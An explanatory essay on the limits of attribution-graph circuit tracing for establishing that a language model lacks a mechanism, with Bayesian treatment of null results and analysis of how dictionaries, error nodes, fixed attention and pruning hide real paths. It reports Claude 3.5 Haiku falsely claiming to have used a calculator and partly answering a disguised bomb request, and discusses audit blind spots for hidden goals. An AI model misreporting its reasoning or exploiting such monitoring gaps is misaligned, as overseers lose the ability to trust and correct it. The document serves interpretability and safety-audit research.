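# What interpretability tracing can establish about behaviour a model does not show

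## Absent outputs and the graphs used to explain outputs

Circuit tracing is a method for following the internal steps by which a language model turns a prompt into an output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks do from their inner workings. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of the model's internal activity contributed to each other and to one output for one prompt. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the version discussed here in March 2025. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for models whose weights anyone can download. By 2026 Anthropic was trying out attribution graphs in the alignment assessment of a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

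An attribution graph explains something a model did, but safety researchers often need to explain something it did not do. If a model answers a request that its developers trained it to refuse, a researcher can trace the answer token by token and learn which parts of the prompt led to which words. That trace may not explain why the model didn't refuse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, which began to answer a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. The graphs explained the words the model wrote, but not why it hadn't started to refuse.

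### What the graph is made of

A language model reads text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more probable. An absent output therefore usually still has a score. If a model did not refuse a request, for example, the token that would have opened the refusal was scored, but other tokens scored higher. Claude's refusals very often start with "I", as in "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues trace back from that token as a stand-in for the decision to refuse.

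The model processes the prompt through successive layers to produce the scores. Within each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes a diagram of neurons hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLPs using features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to stand for one concept, such as the state of Texas, or an inclination to name a capital city next. A feature's activation is how strongly it is present, and almost all features have zero activation on any given token. The largest set of features for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained 30 million, with about 235 active per token on average.

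Replacing the original model's neurons with features produces a replacement model, which is easier to read but only roughly imitates the original when run on its own. For a smaller 18-layer research model, the best version's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. To get a closer match on a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues copy the original's attention pattern and normalisation (a scaling step), hold both fixed, and add error nodes that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. By construction, this local replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

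### How an edge gets its number

Holding attention fixed has a mathematical payoff: the direct effect of one feature on a later one reduces to a multiplication. For a source feature s and a target t,

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt, w(s→t) is the weight of the connection, and A(s→t) is the contribution that the graph draws as an edge. The weight measures how well the source's output, carried forward through the fixed attention and the model's direct connections between layers, lines up with the pattern that the target responds to. A negative weight means inhibition: the source pushes the target down. The total input to the target is the sum of its incoming edges,

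h(t) = A(s₁→t) + A(s₂→t) + …

where the sources also include the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. If t is a feature and h(t) clears its threshold, the feature becomes active with that value. Otherwise its activation is zero.

In an invented example, one source has activation 4 and weight 0.5, so it contributes 2, and another has activation 3 and weight −0.6, so it contributes −1.8. The target's input is therefore 0.2. If its threshold is 1, it stays at zero, although without the second source it would have been active at 2. The graph omits the target because by default it includes only active features, and it omits the target's onward edges because zero times any weight is zero. A feature can thus be inactive because nothing in the prompt drives it, or because the prompt does drive it and other features suppress it. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026)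 applies this distinction to safety features in particular. The two cases look the same in a standard attribution graph.

The researcher builds the graph backwards from the chosen output token, computing its incoming edges, then the incoming edges of the features those edges come from, and so on back to the prompt. A chain of edges from prompt to output is a path. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the researcher prunes the nodes and edges that contribute least. The method works with more than one kind of dictionary and input. *ADAG* (2026), a pipeline by Arora and colleagues, builds its graphs from the model's own neurons, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same calculations to a model that takes images as well as text.

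### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The standard illustration is a prompt that Lindsey and colleagues gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completes it with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. Or it might have seen so many similar sentences in training that it goes straight from Dallas to Austin.

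In the graph, features for Dallas contribute to features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" contribute to a group labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed a "say Austin" group, which raises the score of the token "Austin". The Dallas features also have direct positive edges to "Austin", so a shortcut works alongside the path through Texas.

All of that describes the replacement model. To check it against the original, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the "say a capital" group largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most telling test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features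 taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". That is hard to explain unless the model was using the state to find the capital.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, repeated the exercise on 100 prompts of this form with a small open model, Gemma-2-2B. The middle step was a US state in half of the prompts and a country in the other half. A language model sorted the features of each graph into labelled groups, and in 97 graphs it produced a group for the right state or country. A human reviewer found the relevant features in two of the other three graphs, where the sorting had overlooked them, but the third had none.

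In the last graph, Gemma may have answered by a shortcut and never represented the state or country at all. But Patel and colleagues had pruned these graphs heavily, to roughly the 40 to 80 most influential nodes, so a weak middle step could have been removed. Automatic labels can also make a step look absent. If the reviewer had trusted them for the two graphs that needed a second look, the tally would have shown three missing steps instead of one.

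### Explaining an absence and inferring one

The bomb-making case and the hundredth capital prompt pose different tasks, though both involve something that is not there.

In the refusal example, the transcript shows that the model answered when it should have refused, and the task is to explain why it did not refuse. The graph, however, traces back from the token the model did produce. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review by researchers from several laboratories, Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey listed this limitation among the open problems: a graph can account for what the model did, but not for its failure to do something else. Explaining the missing refusal requires something from outside the ordinary graph, such as a comparison with a prompt that the model did refuse, or a guess about which inactive feature to examine.

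With the capital prompt, the conclusion is that something is absent. A researcher finds no path through some step in a graph and wonders whether the model skipped it. Lindsey and colleagues faced this question when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contained no evidence of a real calculation, and the researchers took the answer to be a guess. They cautioned that the model might be doing computations their method cannot see, such as favouring certain digits because cosines tend to fall near 1 or −1.

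When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the rhyme word are sometimes active before the second line begins, which suggests that the model plans ahead. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. To explain the other half, they suggested that the model may not always plan, or that their dictionary may lack features for some of the planned words.

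A developer who acts on a wrong explanation of a known absence will fix the wrong thing. Wrongly inferring that a mechanism is absent is more dangerous in an audit, because someone then signs a false assurance that the model lacks it.

### Four kinds of absence claim

Statements of the form "the model doesn't do X" vary a great deal in how much they assert. Four kinds recur in this field, each asking for more evidence than the one before:

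1. This output did not come on this prompt.
2. The model did not perform this internal step on this prompt.
3. The model never does this on any prompt of some kind.
4. The model cannot do this.

Reading the transcript, without any tracing, is usually enough to check a claim that an output is absent. But models commonly pick their tokens with some randomness, so a refusal missing from one run may appear in the next. The output scores are then a better guide than a single transcript.

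Tracing is needed to support claims about a model's internal steps, because the output alone cannot establish them. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked which one other symptom to ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the model named it only afterwards, when it gave its reasons. Yet features for preeclampsia were already active when the model chose its answer, and when the researchers inhibited them, the model asked about decreased appetite instead. So a step can shape an answer that does not mention it. A model could also give the right answer without the expected step. If it had a strong enough shortcut from Dallas to Austin, it could name the capital of the state containing Dallas without using a representation of Texas.

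A claim that a model never does something covers every case, including prompts nobody has tried, and one counterexample refutes it. Auditors often want such claims, for example that a model never acts on a concealed goal when it talks to users. These claims are about a disposition, meaning what the model tends to do across a range of situations.

Saying that a model cannot do something is a stronger claim than saying that it does not, since a model may have the machinery for something it never does in ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a plain question about how to make a bomb but began to answer a disguised version of it. The refusal was evidence of the model's disposition, but very little evidence of what it knew. To show that a model cannot do something, researchers would have to rule out that unusual prompts, and arguably further training, could elicit the behaviour.

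### From graph to model, and from one prompt to many

An absence claim based on a trace is about the original model, but the graph describes the local replacement model, so the claim depends on how well the two correspond. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by ablating features (switching them off) in the original and comparing the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs ordered the effects perfectly. They also made the same changes in both models and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the layers after that.

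Figures like these are tolerable for a path that the graph contains, because the researcher can test that path, as with the swap from Texas to California. A missing path cannot be tested this way because the graph has no feature to switch off. The path may also be missing because of an error node, the fixed attention or the pruning, rather than because of the model. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If most graphs leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained, a graph would often lack the path a researcher was looking for even if the mechanism were there.

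Claims that a model never does something, or cannot do it, face a second problem, because they cover many prompts and an attribution graph covers only one. In another part of the 2025 review, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen compare these graphs to "execution traces", records of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without directly showing how it adds numbers in general. This is a modest limitation for positive findings. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs, which need only one good example, so the Dallas prompt and its interventions are enough to establish that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes reasons in two steps. But a thousand graphs without a path to some dangerous behaviour would not establish that the behaviour never occurs, since an untested prompt might trigger it.

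Such graphs could still provide some evidence, and how much depends on how likely the method was to find the mechanism if it existed. Lindsey and colleagues considered using their own tools in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They judged that a failure to find problems would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because there was a significant chance that they had missed the problem.

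## When finding nothing is evidence that nothing is there

How much a failed search should lower suspicion of a model depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Concluding that nothing is there because a search found nothing is a form of the argument from ignorance, which takes a claim to be false because nobody has evidence for it, or true because nobody has evidence against it. Textbooks have long listed this argument among the fallacies, and some uses of it are plainly bad. For example, nobody has disproved that ghosts exist, but that is a poor reason to believe in them.

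People rely every day, without going wrong, on arguments from ignorance, which conclude that something is false because nobody has found it to be true. Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, describes a traveller who reads the timetable for the train from Belfast to Dublin, sees stops at Dundalk and Drogheda but not Newry, and tells a friend that the train does not stop at Newry. Douglas Walton's book *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) examines when such reasoning is reasonable and when it is fallacious. A later version of Walton's scheme has two premises, that people would know A if it were true and that they do not know it. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, objects that the first premise does not specify who would know, or why. Hinton's own version asks whether it is reasonable to expect that reliable evidence of A would be available if A were true. When the evidence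 comes from a search, this means that the search would probably have found the thing if it were there.

In the early months of the BSE epidemic in British cattle, the authorities encouraged people to keep eating beef because there was no evidence that the disease passed to humans. It later turned out that it did. Diseases of this type incubate for years, as Cummings points out, so the evidence could not have appeared yet even if people were already infected, and its absence did not show that beef was safe.

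Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that, contrary to the popular motto, absence of evidence is evidence of absence whenever the search was more likely to turn up evidence if the thing exists than if it does not. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is some evidence that no bear has visited. If a friend in the cabin always covers up bear tracks, it is no evidence, because there would be no tracks either way. Not having seen tracks is also no evidence for someone who never looked at the snow.

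The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), uses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone pulls a net out of a lake and finds that every fish in it is more than ten inches long. If the holes in the net let through anything under ten inches, the catch is not evidence that the lake has no smaller fish, because the net would have caught none either way. A feature dictionary can miss things in the same way. If it has no feature for a planned rhyme word, the graph will not show the plan, whether or not the model made one.

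### How much a null result should change a belief

Most searches are neither perfect nor useless, so it helps to put numbers on them. Let d be the probability that a search finds a mechanism if the model has it, and f the probability of a false alarm, meaning that the search reports the mechanism when the model lacks it. In tracing, a false alarm might come from a mislabelled feature. The miss rate is 1 − d. A null result, in which the search finds nothing, changes the odds that the mechanism is present by a factor known as the likelihood ratio:

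odds after the null = odds before × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

The numerator is the probability of finding nothing if the mechanism is there, and the denominator is the probability of finding nothing if it is not. When the two are equal, as with the wide-holed net, the ratio is 1 and finding nothing is not evidence either way.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous mechanism, and searches for it with a tool whose detection rate is d = 0.6 and whose false positive rate is f = 0.05. Among 1,000 such models, 200 would have the mechanism, and the tool would miss it in 80 of them. The other 800 would lack it, and the tool would find nothing in 760 of those. The tool would therefore find nothing in 840 models, of which 80, or about 9.5%, have the mechanism. So if the search finds nothing, the auditor should lower the estimate from 20% to about 9.5%, a drop of roughly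 half.

The table repeats the calculation for other detection rates, keeping the 20% starting point and f = 0.05. The last column gives the probability if the search had found the mechanism instead.

| Detection rate d | Likelihood ratio of a null | Probability after a null | Probability after a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 16.5% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 9.5% | 75% |
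| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.3% | 83% |

In the first row, the tool reports the mechanism equally often whether it is there or not, so its results are not evidence either way. The second row is probably closer to present-day tracing than the last. Lindsey and colleagues' success rate of about a quarter is not a detection rate, but if d were 0.25, a null result would lower the auditor's probability that the mechanism is present only from 20% to 16.5%, the very modest update they described.

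The value of d must account for the whole search, not just the tool. The mechanism must be active on the chosen prompt, appear in the graph, and be recognisable to whoever reads it. If each stage has a 0.85 chance of success, given success at the previous one, d is about 0.61. Researchers can measure d by planting a known behaviour in a model and testing whether the search finds it. Without such a measurement, d is a guess, and so is any probability calculated from it.

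With a weak tool, a find changes the auditor's mind much more than a null does. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) show that, for someone who starts at 50% and uses a test that is better than chance, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one whenever the test is more likely to give a negative result when the thing is absent than a positive result when it is present. The tool with d = 0.6 and f = 0.05 meets this condition. If the auditor starts at 50%, a find would make them 92% sure that the mechanism is there, while a null would make them only 70% sure that it is not. This is one reason why a tool can be good enough for case studies of mechanisms that researchers have found, but not for ruling mechanisms out.

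On this view, the ghost argument has the same form as the timetable argument but is much weaker. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) likewise regard the textbook fallacies as weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones.

An auditor can refuse to approve a model at 9.5%, or even at 1.3%, without disputing the arithmetic. Walton classed treating a gun as loaded because you do not know that it is unloaded as an argument from ignorance. Hinton objects that this is a precaution, because not knowing is a reason to act as though the gun were loaded but no reason to believe that it is. The auditor's refusal can be the same kind of precaution.

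### Why searching again may not help

An auditor can make up for a weak search by repeating it, provided the errors of the searches are independent. If each search has a detection rate of d = 0.6 and a false-positive rate of f = 0.05, each one that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the behaviour is present by 0.42. Three such results lower the probability from 20% to about 1.8%, which is nearly as low as one would with d = 0.95.

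But errors are rarely independent when the searches use the same tool. To count a second null properly, the auditor needs the probability that the second search finds the mechanism given that the first one missed it. If the later searches miss whatever the first missed, that probability is zero. Suppose also that any false alarm the tool would raise would have appeared in the first search. Then the second and third nulls were certain to follow the first, with or without the mechanism, and the probability that the mechanism is present stays at 9.5% after all three.

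Real cases will often fall somewhere in between. Tracing a second prompt can add evidence, because it might activate a mechanism that was inactive on the first. But it cannot reveal a feature that the dictionary lacks, because the dictionary is the same for every prompt. Suppose a tool cannot detect 30% of the relevant mechanisms on any prompt, and eventually finds the rest. An auditor who starts with a 20% probability that the model has such a mechanism can never get below about 7%, even after a thousand traces that find nothing. An auditor who treated those thousand results as independent would end up almost certain that the model was safe.

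The auditor would do better to use a tool that fails for different reasons. ADAG, for example, builds its graphs from the model's own neurons, so it cannot miss a step because a dictionary has no feature for it. It may still share other weaknesses with the feature-based method, such as missing a mechanism that the prompt never triggers. The auditor has to check for these before multiplying the two methods' likelihood ratios.

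### When a graph can count as a complete record

The traveller with the timetable assumed that it was complete, and therefore that the train did not stop at any station missing from it, rather than estimating a detection rate. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gave this closed-world assumption its standard treatment for databases. Under the assumption, a system treats a fact as false if it cannot derive that fact from its records. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the system concludes that the flight does not connect those cities. Under the open-world assumption, the system would conclude nothing either way.

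Closed-world and open-world systems can answer the same query differently. In one of Reiter's examples, a database lists which of four teachers, a to d, teach which students, and it links only a and b to student B. Asked who does not teach B, a closed-world system answers c and d, while an open-world system names nobody, because no record says that c or d does not teach B. Most people would want the closed-world answer, but Reiter is explicit that it presumes total knowledge of the domain. If the person who compiled the list did not know whether a teaches C, leaving that pair out would falsely imply that a is known not to teach C.

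Programmers use a related rule in logic programs. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, allows a system to infer that P is false if every possible proof of P fails. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Argumentation Schemes*, recognise this as an argument from ignorance. They add that a record can be complete for one relation and incomplete for another, and that the program's designer has to decide which relations are complete.

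The same applies to an attribution graph. Before pruning, it contains every dictionary feature that was active on the prompt and every direct edge between them. So if the unpruned graph has no node for a particular Texas feature, that feature had zero activation in the replacement model. Hinton would hardly call this an argument from ignorance. He distinguishes not knowing that an item is in the data from knowing that it is not, and the researcher here knows the feature is absent. After pruning, the researcher can no longer conclude this from a missing node, which may have been active but small.

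Even an unpruned graph is an incomplete record of the original model. A researcher who finds no Texas feature and concludes that the model has no representation of Texas is assuming that the dictionary would have a feature for Texas if the model represented it.

Still, a record can be more or less complete. Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with a staff picnic. You ask the organiser whether Smith is coming and hear that Smith hasn't said he isn't. If nobody has replied yet, this tells you nothing. If everybody has replied, Smith is coming, and in between your confidence should rise with the number of replies. For a graph, the error nodes, which hold what the features fail to reproduce, are a bit like the colleagues who have not answered. If they supply 2% of the input to the "say Austin" features, there is little room for an unseen direct contribution from anything else. If they supply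 40%, there is plenty. (A low figure is reassuring only about the replacement model.)

Treating an incomplete record as complete can lead to a contradiction. In Reiter's example, a database holds only the information that a or b has some property, without specifying which. The system cannot derive either claim individually, so the closed-world rule makes both false, which contradicts the database. A heavily pruned graph can cause a similar problem. Suppose a researcher has established that Gemma must have reached "Austin" either through a representation of Texas or by a direct shortcut from Dallas, and the pruned graph shows neither. Treating the graph as complete would rule out both routes even though the model gave the answer, so the researcher should conclude that the graph is missing something.

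### One example or a complete search

Completeness matters so much because of the logical form of absence claims. An existential claim is a claim that at least one thing of some kind exists, such as a path from Dallas through Texas to "Austin". One example proves it, though the example needs checking because searches raise false alarms. Replacing Texas with California was one such check. Denying an existential claim means making a universal claim, in this case that nothing in the model is a path of that kind. One example refutes the universal claim, but failed searches prove it only if together they cover every place where such a path could be.

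Cummings imagines that health officials test 10,000 restaurant workers in New York for hepatitis A, but the scientists reviewing the study read only the 2,500 results from the north of the city. One positive result would prove that some restaurant worker carries the virus. If all 2,500 are negative, a carrier could still be among the other 7,500. Reading all 10,000 results would show whether any of the tested workers carries the virus, as far as the test is accurate, but not whether any untested worker does.

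Tracing has the same nested domains. A computer can search an entire unpruned graph, so a researcher can establish that it contains no path through a given feature. It is harder to establish whether the original model took such a path on that prompt, for the reasons above. A claim about every prompt covers far more cases than anyone could trace. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token prompts.

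Checking only the most likely places is also not enough. *Reasoning from paradigms and negative evidence* (2011) argues that in ordinary inference, someone who rules out only two of several alternatives has a weak case for what remains, even if those two were the most probable. Tracing many prompts can support a claim about how often a behaviour occurs on similar prompts. To cover every prompt without trying each one, researchers would need a proof about the network itself, and such proofs quickly come to require a lot of computation.

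Some claims about models combine the two forms, which can make even a counterexample hard to establish. One such claim is that on every capital prompt, some part of Gemma represents the state or country. A single exception would refute it, and the one prompt where Patel and colleagues found no step representing the place may be one. To confirm that, they would have to show that no part of the model represents the place on that prompt.

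The claim that a model recognises the danger in every harmful request has the same form. When Claude 3.5 Haiku began to write bomb-making instructions, the transcript showed that it does not always refuse such requests. But the model might have recognised the danger and answered anyway, so the transcript did not refute the claim about recognition.

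## How a real mechanism can be missing from an attribution graph

An attribution graph is built through a series of approximations, from the dictionary of features to the final pruning, and each can lose a path that the model used. When a graph shows no path through some step, the researcher therefore has to consider which approximations could have lost a real one.

### Steps the dictionary has no feature for

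The first loss happens before tracing begins, when the dictionary has no feature for a step in the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues call the activity that their features leave unexplained "dark matter". They attribute it partly to the fact that even their dictionaries are too small to hold a feature for every concept a model might represent. A gap in the middle of a chain also cuts off the steps before it. If a model goes from A to B to C and the dictionary lacks B, a researcher tracing back from C can't reach A. A may still appear in the graph, but nothing connects it to the output.

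Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, which creates long chains that can break at many points. This is one reason Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer features, which read the model's activity at one layer but can write to all later ones. For an analogy prompt about Copenhagen, separate dictionaries for each layer gave a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer dictionary collapsed these into features in the first layer.

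A dictionary can also divide a concept too finely, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to have narrower features. So a researcher who finds a "say 'during'" feature in one graph may not find it in another, even though the model is doing much the same thing. Grouping related features by hand helps if the researcher recognises all of them.

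In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that should belong to a general one. For example, the dictionary might contain a feature for US cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles. That feature would be inactive on a prompt about New York, although the model may well represent New York as a US city. Similarly, a feature labelled "dangerous request" could in principle fail to activate on the specific danger an auditor is asking about.

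Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found many similar false absences. They compared the base and chat-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, using a crosscoder, which here means one dictionary shared by both models. Each feature has one direction per model. If the length of a feature's direction in the base model is close to zero, researchers usually conclude that the base model lacks the concept and that chat training introduced it. By this criterion, 3,176 features existed only in the chat model.

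Most of the features that seemed specific to the chat model turned out not to be. The crosscoder's training penalises long directions, so if a concept matters less in the base model than in the chat model, shrinking its base direction to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The concept is still present in the base model's activity, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error. In other cases, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model from different features.

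To detect both problems, the researchers took each supposedly chat-only feature and asked how well it could explain the base model's activity anyway. They found the scale β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d − h(x)‖²

where f(x) is the feature's activation on a piece of text x, d is its direction in the chat model, and h(x) is the base model's activity. They then divided this β by the one they got from the same calculation for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it about equally. Fitting the base model's reconstruction and its error separately showed which of the two problems had occurred.

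Changing the training largely fixed this. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, without penalising the length of directions, produced chat-only features that were mostly genuine. The penalty term had made thousands of concepts seem to be missing from a model. The dictionaries used for circuit tracing are also trained with a sparsity penalty, so a concept missing from them may still be present in the model.

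Crosscoders that span the layers of a single model also have gaps. *fmxcoders* reports that only one or two layers effectively drive each feature in a standard crosscoder, on average. These features mostly pick up surface patterns such as digits, while features that draw coherently on several layers detect concepts such as US states and cities.

Tracing the model's own neurons doesn't require a trained dictionary. On Gemma-2 models, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that neurons worked about as well as features from trained dictionaries for finding circuits. *ADAG* uses this approach and leaves the model's forward computation intact, so its graphs contain only tokens, neurons and outputs, with no error nodes. It also groups the neurons and describes the groups automatically. But Ameisen and colleagues found neurons considerably harder to interpret than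 features, even when they counted only strong activations, so a researcher might not recognise the path they are looking for even if the neuron graph contains it.

### Where the trace runs into an error node

An attribution graph has an error node for each token position and layer, holding the difference between the MLP's output and the features' reconstruction of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the local replacement model matches the original exactly only because of these nodes. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features explain the output. It would hold even with a very poor dictionary, because the error nodes would then supply nearly all of the MLP output.

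Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one ends there. In the largest dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the normalised reconstruction error averaged about 11.5% for their 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The error on a particular prompt can be far higher.

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused one such prompt, a request for harmful software written in garbled text to disguise it. The graph contained refusal-related features where the reply began, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. Presumably the model refused because of what the request asked for, so the graph was missing a real path from the request to the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the dictionary did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary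 text. This is a problem for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

The reconstruction error can contain information that affects behaviour. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding parts of the chat model's activity to the base model's, running the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measuring how much closer the output came to the real chat model's. Over full responses, the features closed 59% of the gap, and using the chat model's reconstruction error instead closed slightly more. Near the start of a response, which often determines whether a chat model answers or refuses, the features closed 78% of the gap and the error closed less than half as much.

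Researchers use two scores to say how much of a graph the error nodes account for. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives plain definitions of both:

- Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.
- The replacement score is the share of end-to-end influence that runs from the prompt to the output through features alone.

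Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a representative graph built with their largest cross-layer dictionary for the 18-layer model. With per-layer dictionaries, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The two kinds of dictionary score almost the same on completeness, which gives partial credit for incomplete explanations, but very differently on replacement, which does not.

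The length of the paths probably explains most of this. If 80% of the input to every node comes from features or tokens, a two-step path keeps 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and a four-step path keeps 41%. In another of their comparisons, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones. A graph is therefore more likely to lose an elaborate mechanism than a simple one. The mechanisms that worry safety researchers, such as reasoning about whether anyone is watching, may well be elaborate.

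A replacement score of 0.61 means that 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes and can't be traced further. Even with a score of 0.95, a particular path could lie in the other 5%. The scores are also hard to compare between prompts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* found that both scores rose as conversations got longer, in a sample of 300. The cause is unknown, but the prompt's tokens may account for a smaller share of the influence in longer contexts.

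### Why the model looked where it did

Attention determines which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point. Because the method holds attention fixed, an edge between two token positions shows what information moved but not why. This hardly matters for some prompts, but when selecting which tokens to attend to is most of the computation, Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs are essentially useless.

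One example is a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. The graph attributes this answer to features active on the option labelled B. That is correct, but it leaves out how the model identified 1945 as the right year. A researcher who took the graph as complete might conclude that the model had copied a letter without using the dates.

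In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. An attention head, one of the units that move information between positions, gives each earlier position a score for how relevant it is to the current one. The score depends on the model's activity at both positions, so if features describe the activity at each, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

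score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i at the current position, bⱼ and vⱼ are those of feature j at the earlier position, and W is a matrix of the head's weights. With 200 active features at each position, a single head has 40,000 pairs, so researchers rank the pairs by size and examine the largest first. The method also records how much each head contributed to each edge.

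On the World War II question, the extended method found "correct answer" features on the 1945 option. The relevant attention heads generally tend to attend to such features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Experiments that suppressed these features on the 1945 option and activated them on another option supported this account. The earlier graph had left out this path, even though it was already in the model.

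Kamath and colleagues could follow the trace only one stage further back. The "correct answer" features seemed to arise from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid how information from the question contributed. The extension also doesn't readily explain why a head did not attend to a position. Positions compete for attention, so the head may have ignored one because another scored higher or because some features lowered its score. The data include these negative contributions, but researchers have to look for them by hand.

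To keep track of individual heads in this extension, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder features with features that describe the model's activity between layers. As a result, attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the exact prompt. Other ways of tracking heads kept more of the original method but accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

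OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has trained interpretable replacements for the attention layers as well as the MLPs, so that attention has its own nodes in the graph. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes these graphs available for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training it further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. On ten graphs, reaching 90% of the total attribution took 16.1 times fewer connections between positions in the altered GPT-2 than in the ordinary one. This makes a search much more manageable, but whatever the search finds or fails to find is then a fact about the altered model.

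### What pruning throws away

The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues first make every edge weight positive and rescale each node's inputs so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence is the combined strength of all the paths from it to the output. The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It then prunes the edges between those nodes, less strictly. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

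Suppose that eleven separate paths lead to an output. One carries 70% of the influence, another carries 12%, and the remaining nine carry 2% each. A rule that keeps the strongest paths until they reach 80% will keep the first two, which make up 82%, and drop the other nine. Yet the nine together carry 18%, half as much again as the path with 12%. If they are really a single mechanism, perhaps because the dictionary split one concept into nine narrow features, then the graph has lost the second most important mechanism and kept the third. (The published pseudocode is stricter about nodes, keeping them only while the running total stays within the threshold. By that rule the 12% path would go as well.)

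The next table shows what happened when Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for an acronym prompt at four thresholds. For this comparison, they counted pruned nodes as errors in the completeness score.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

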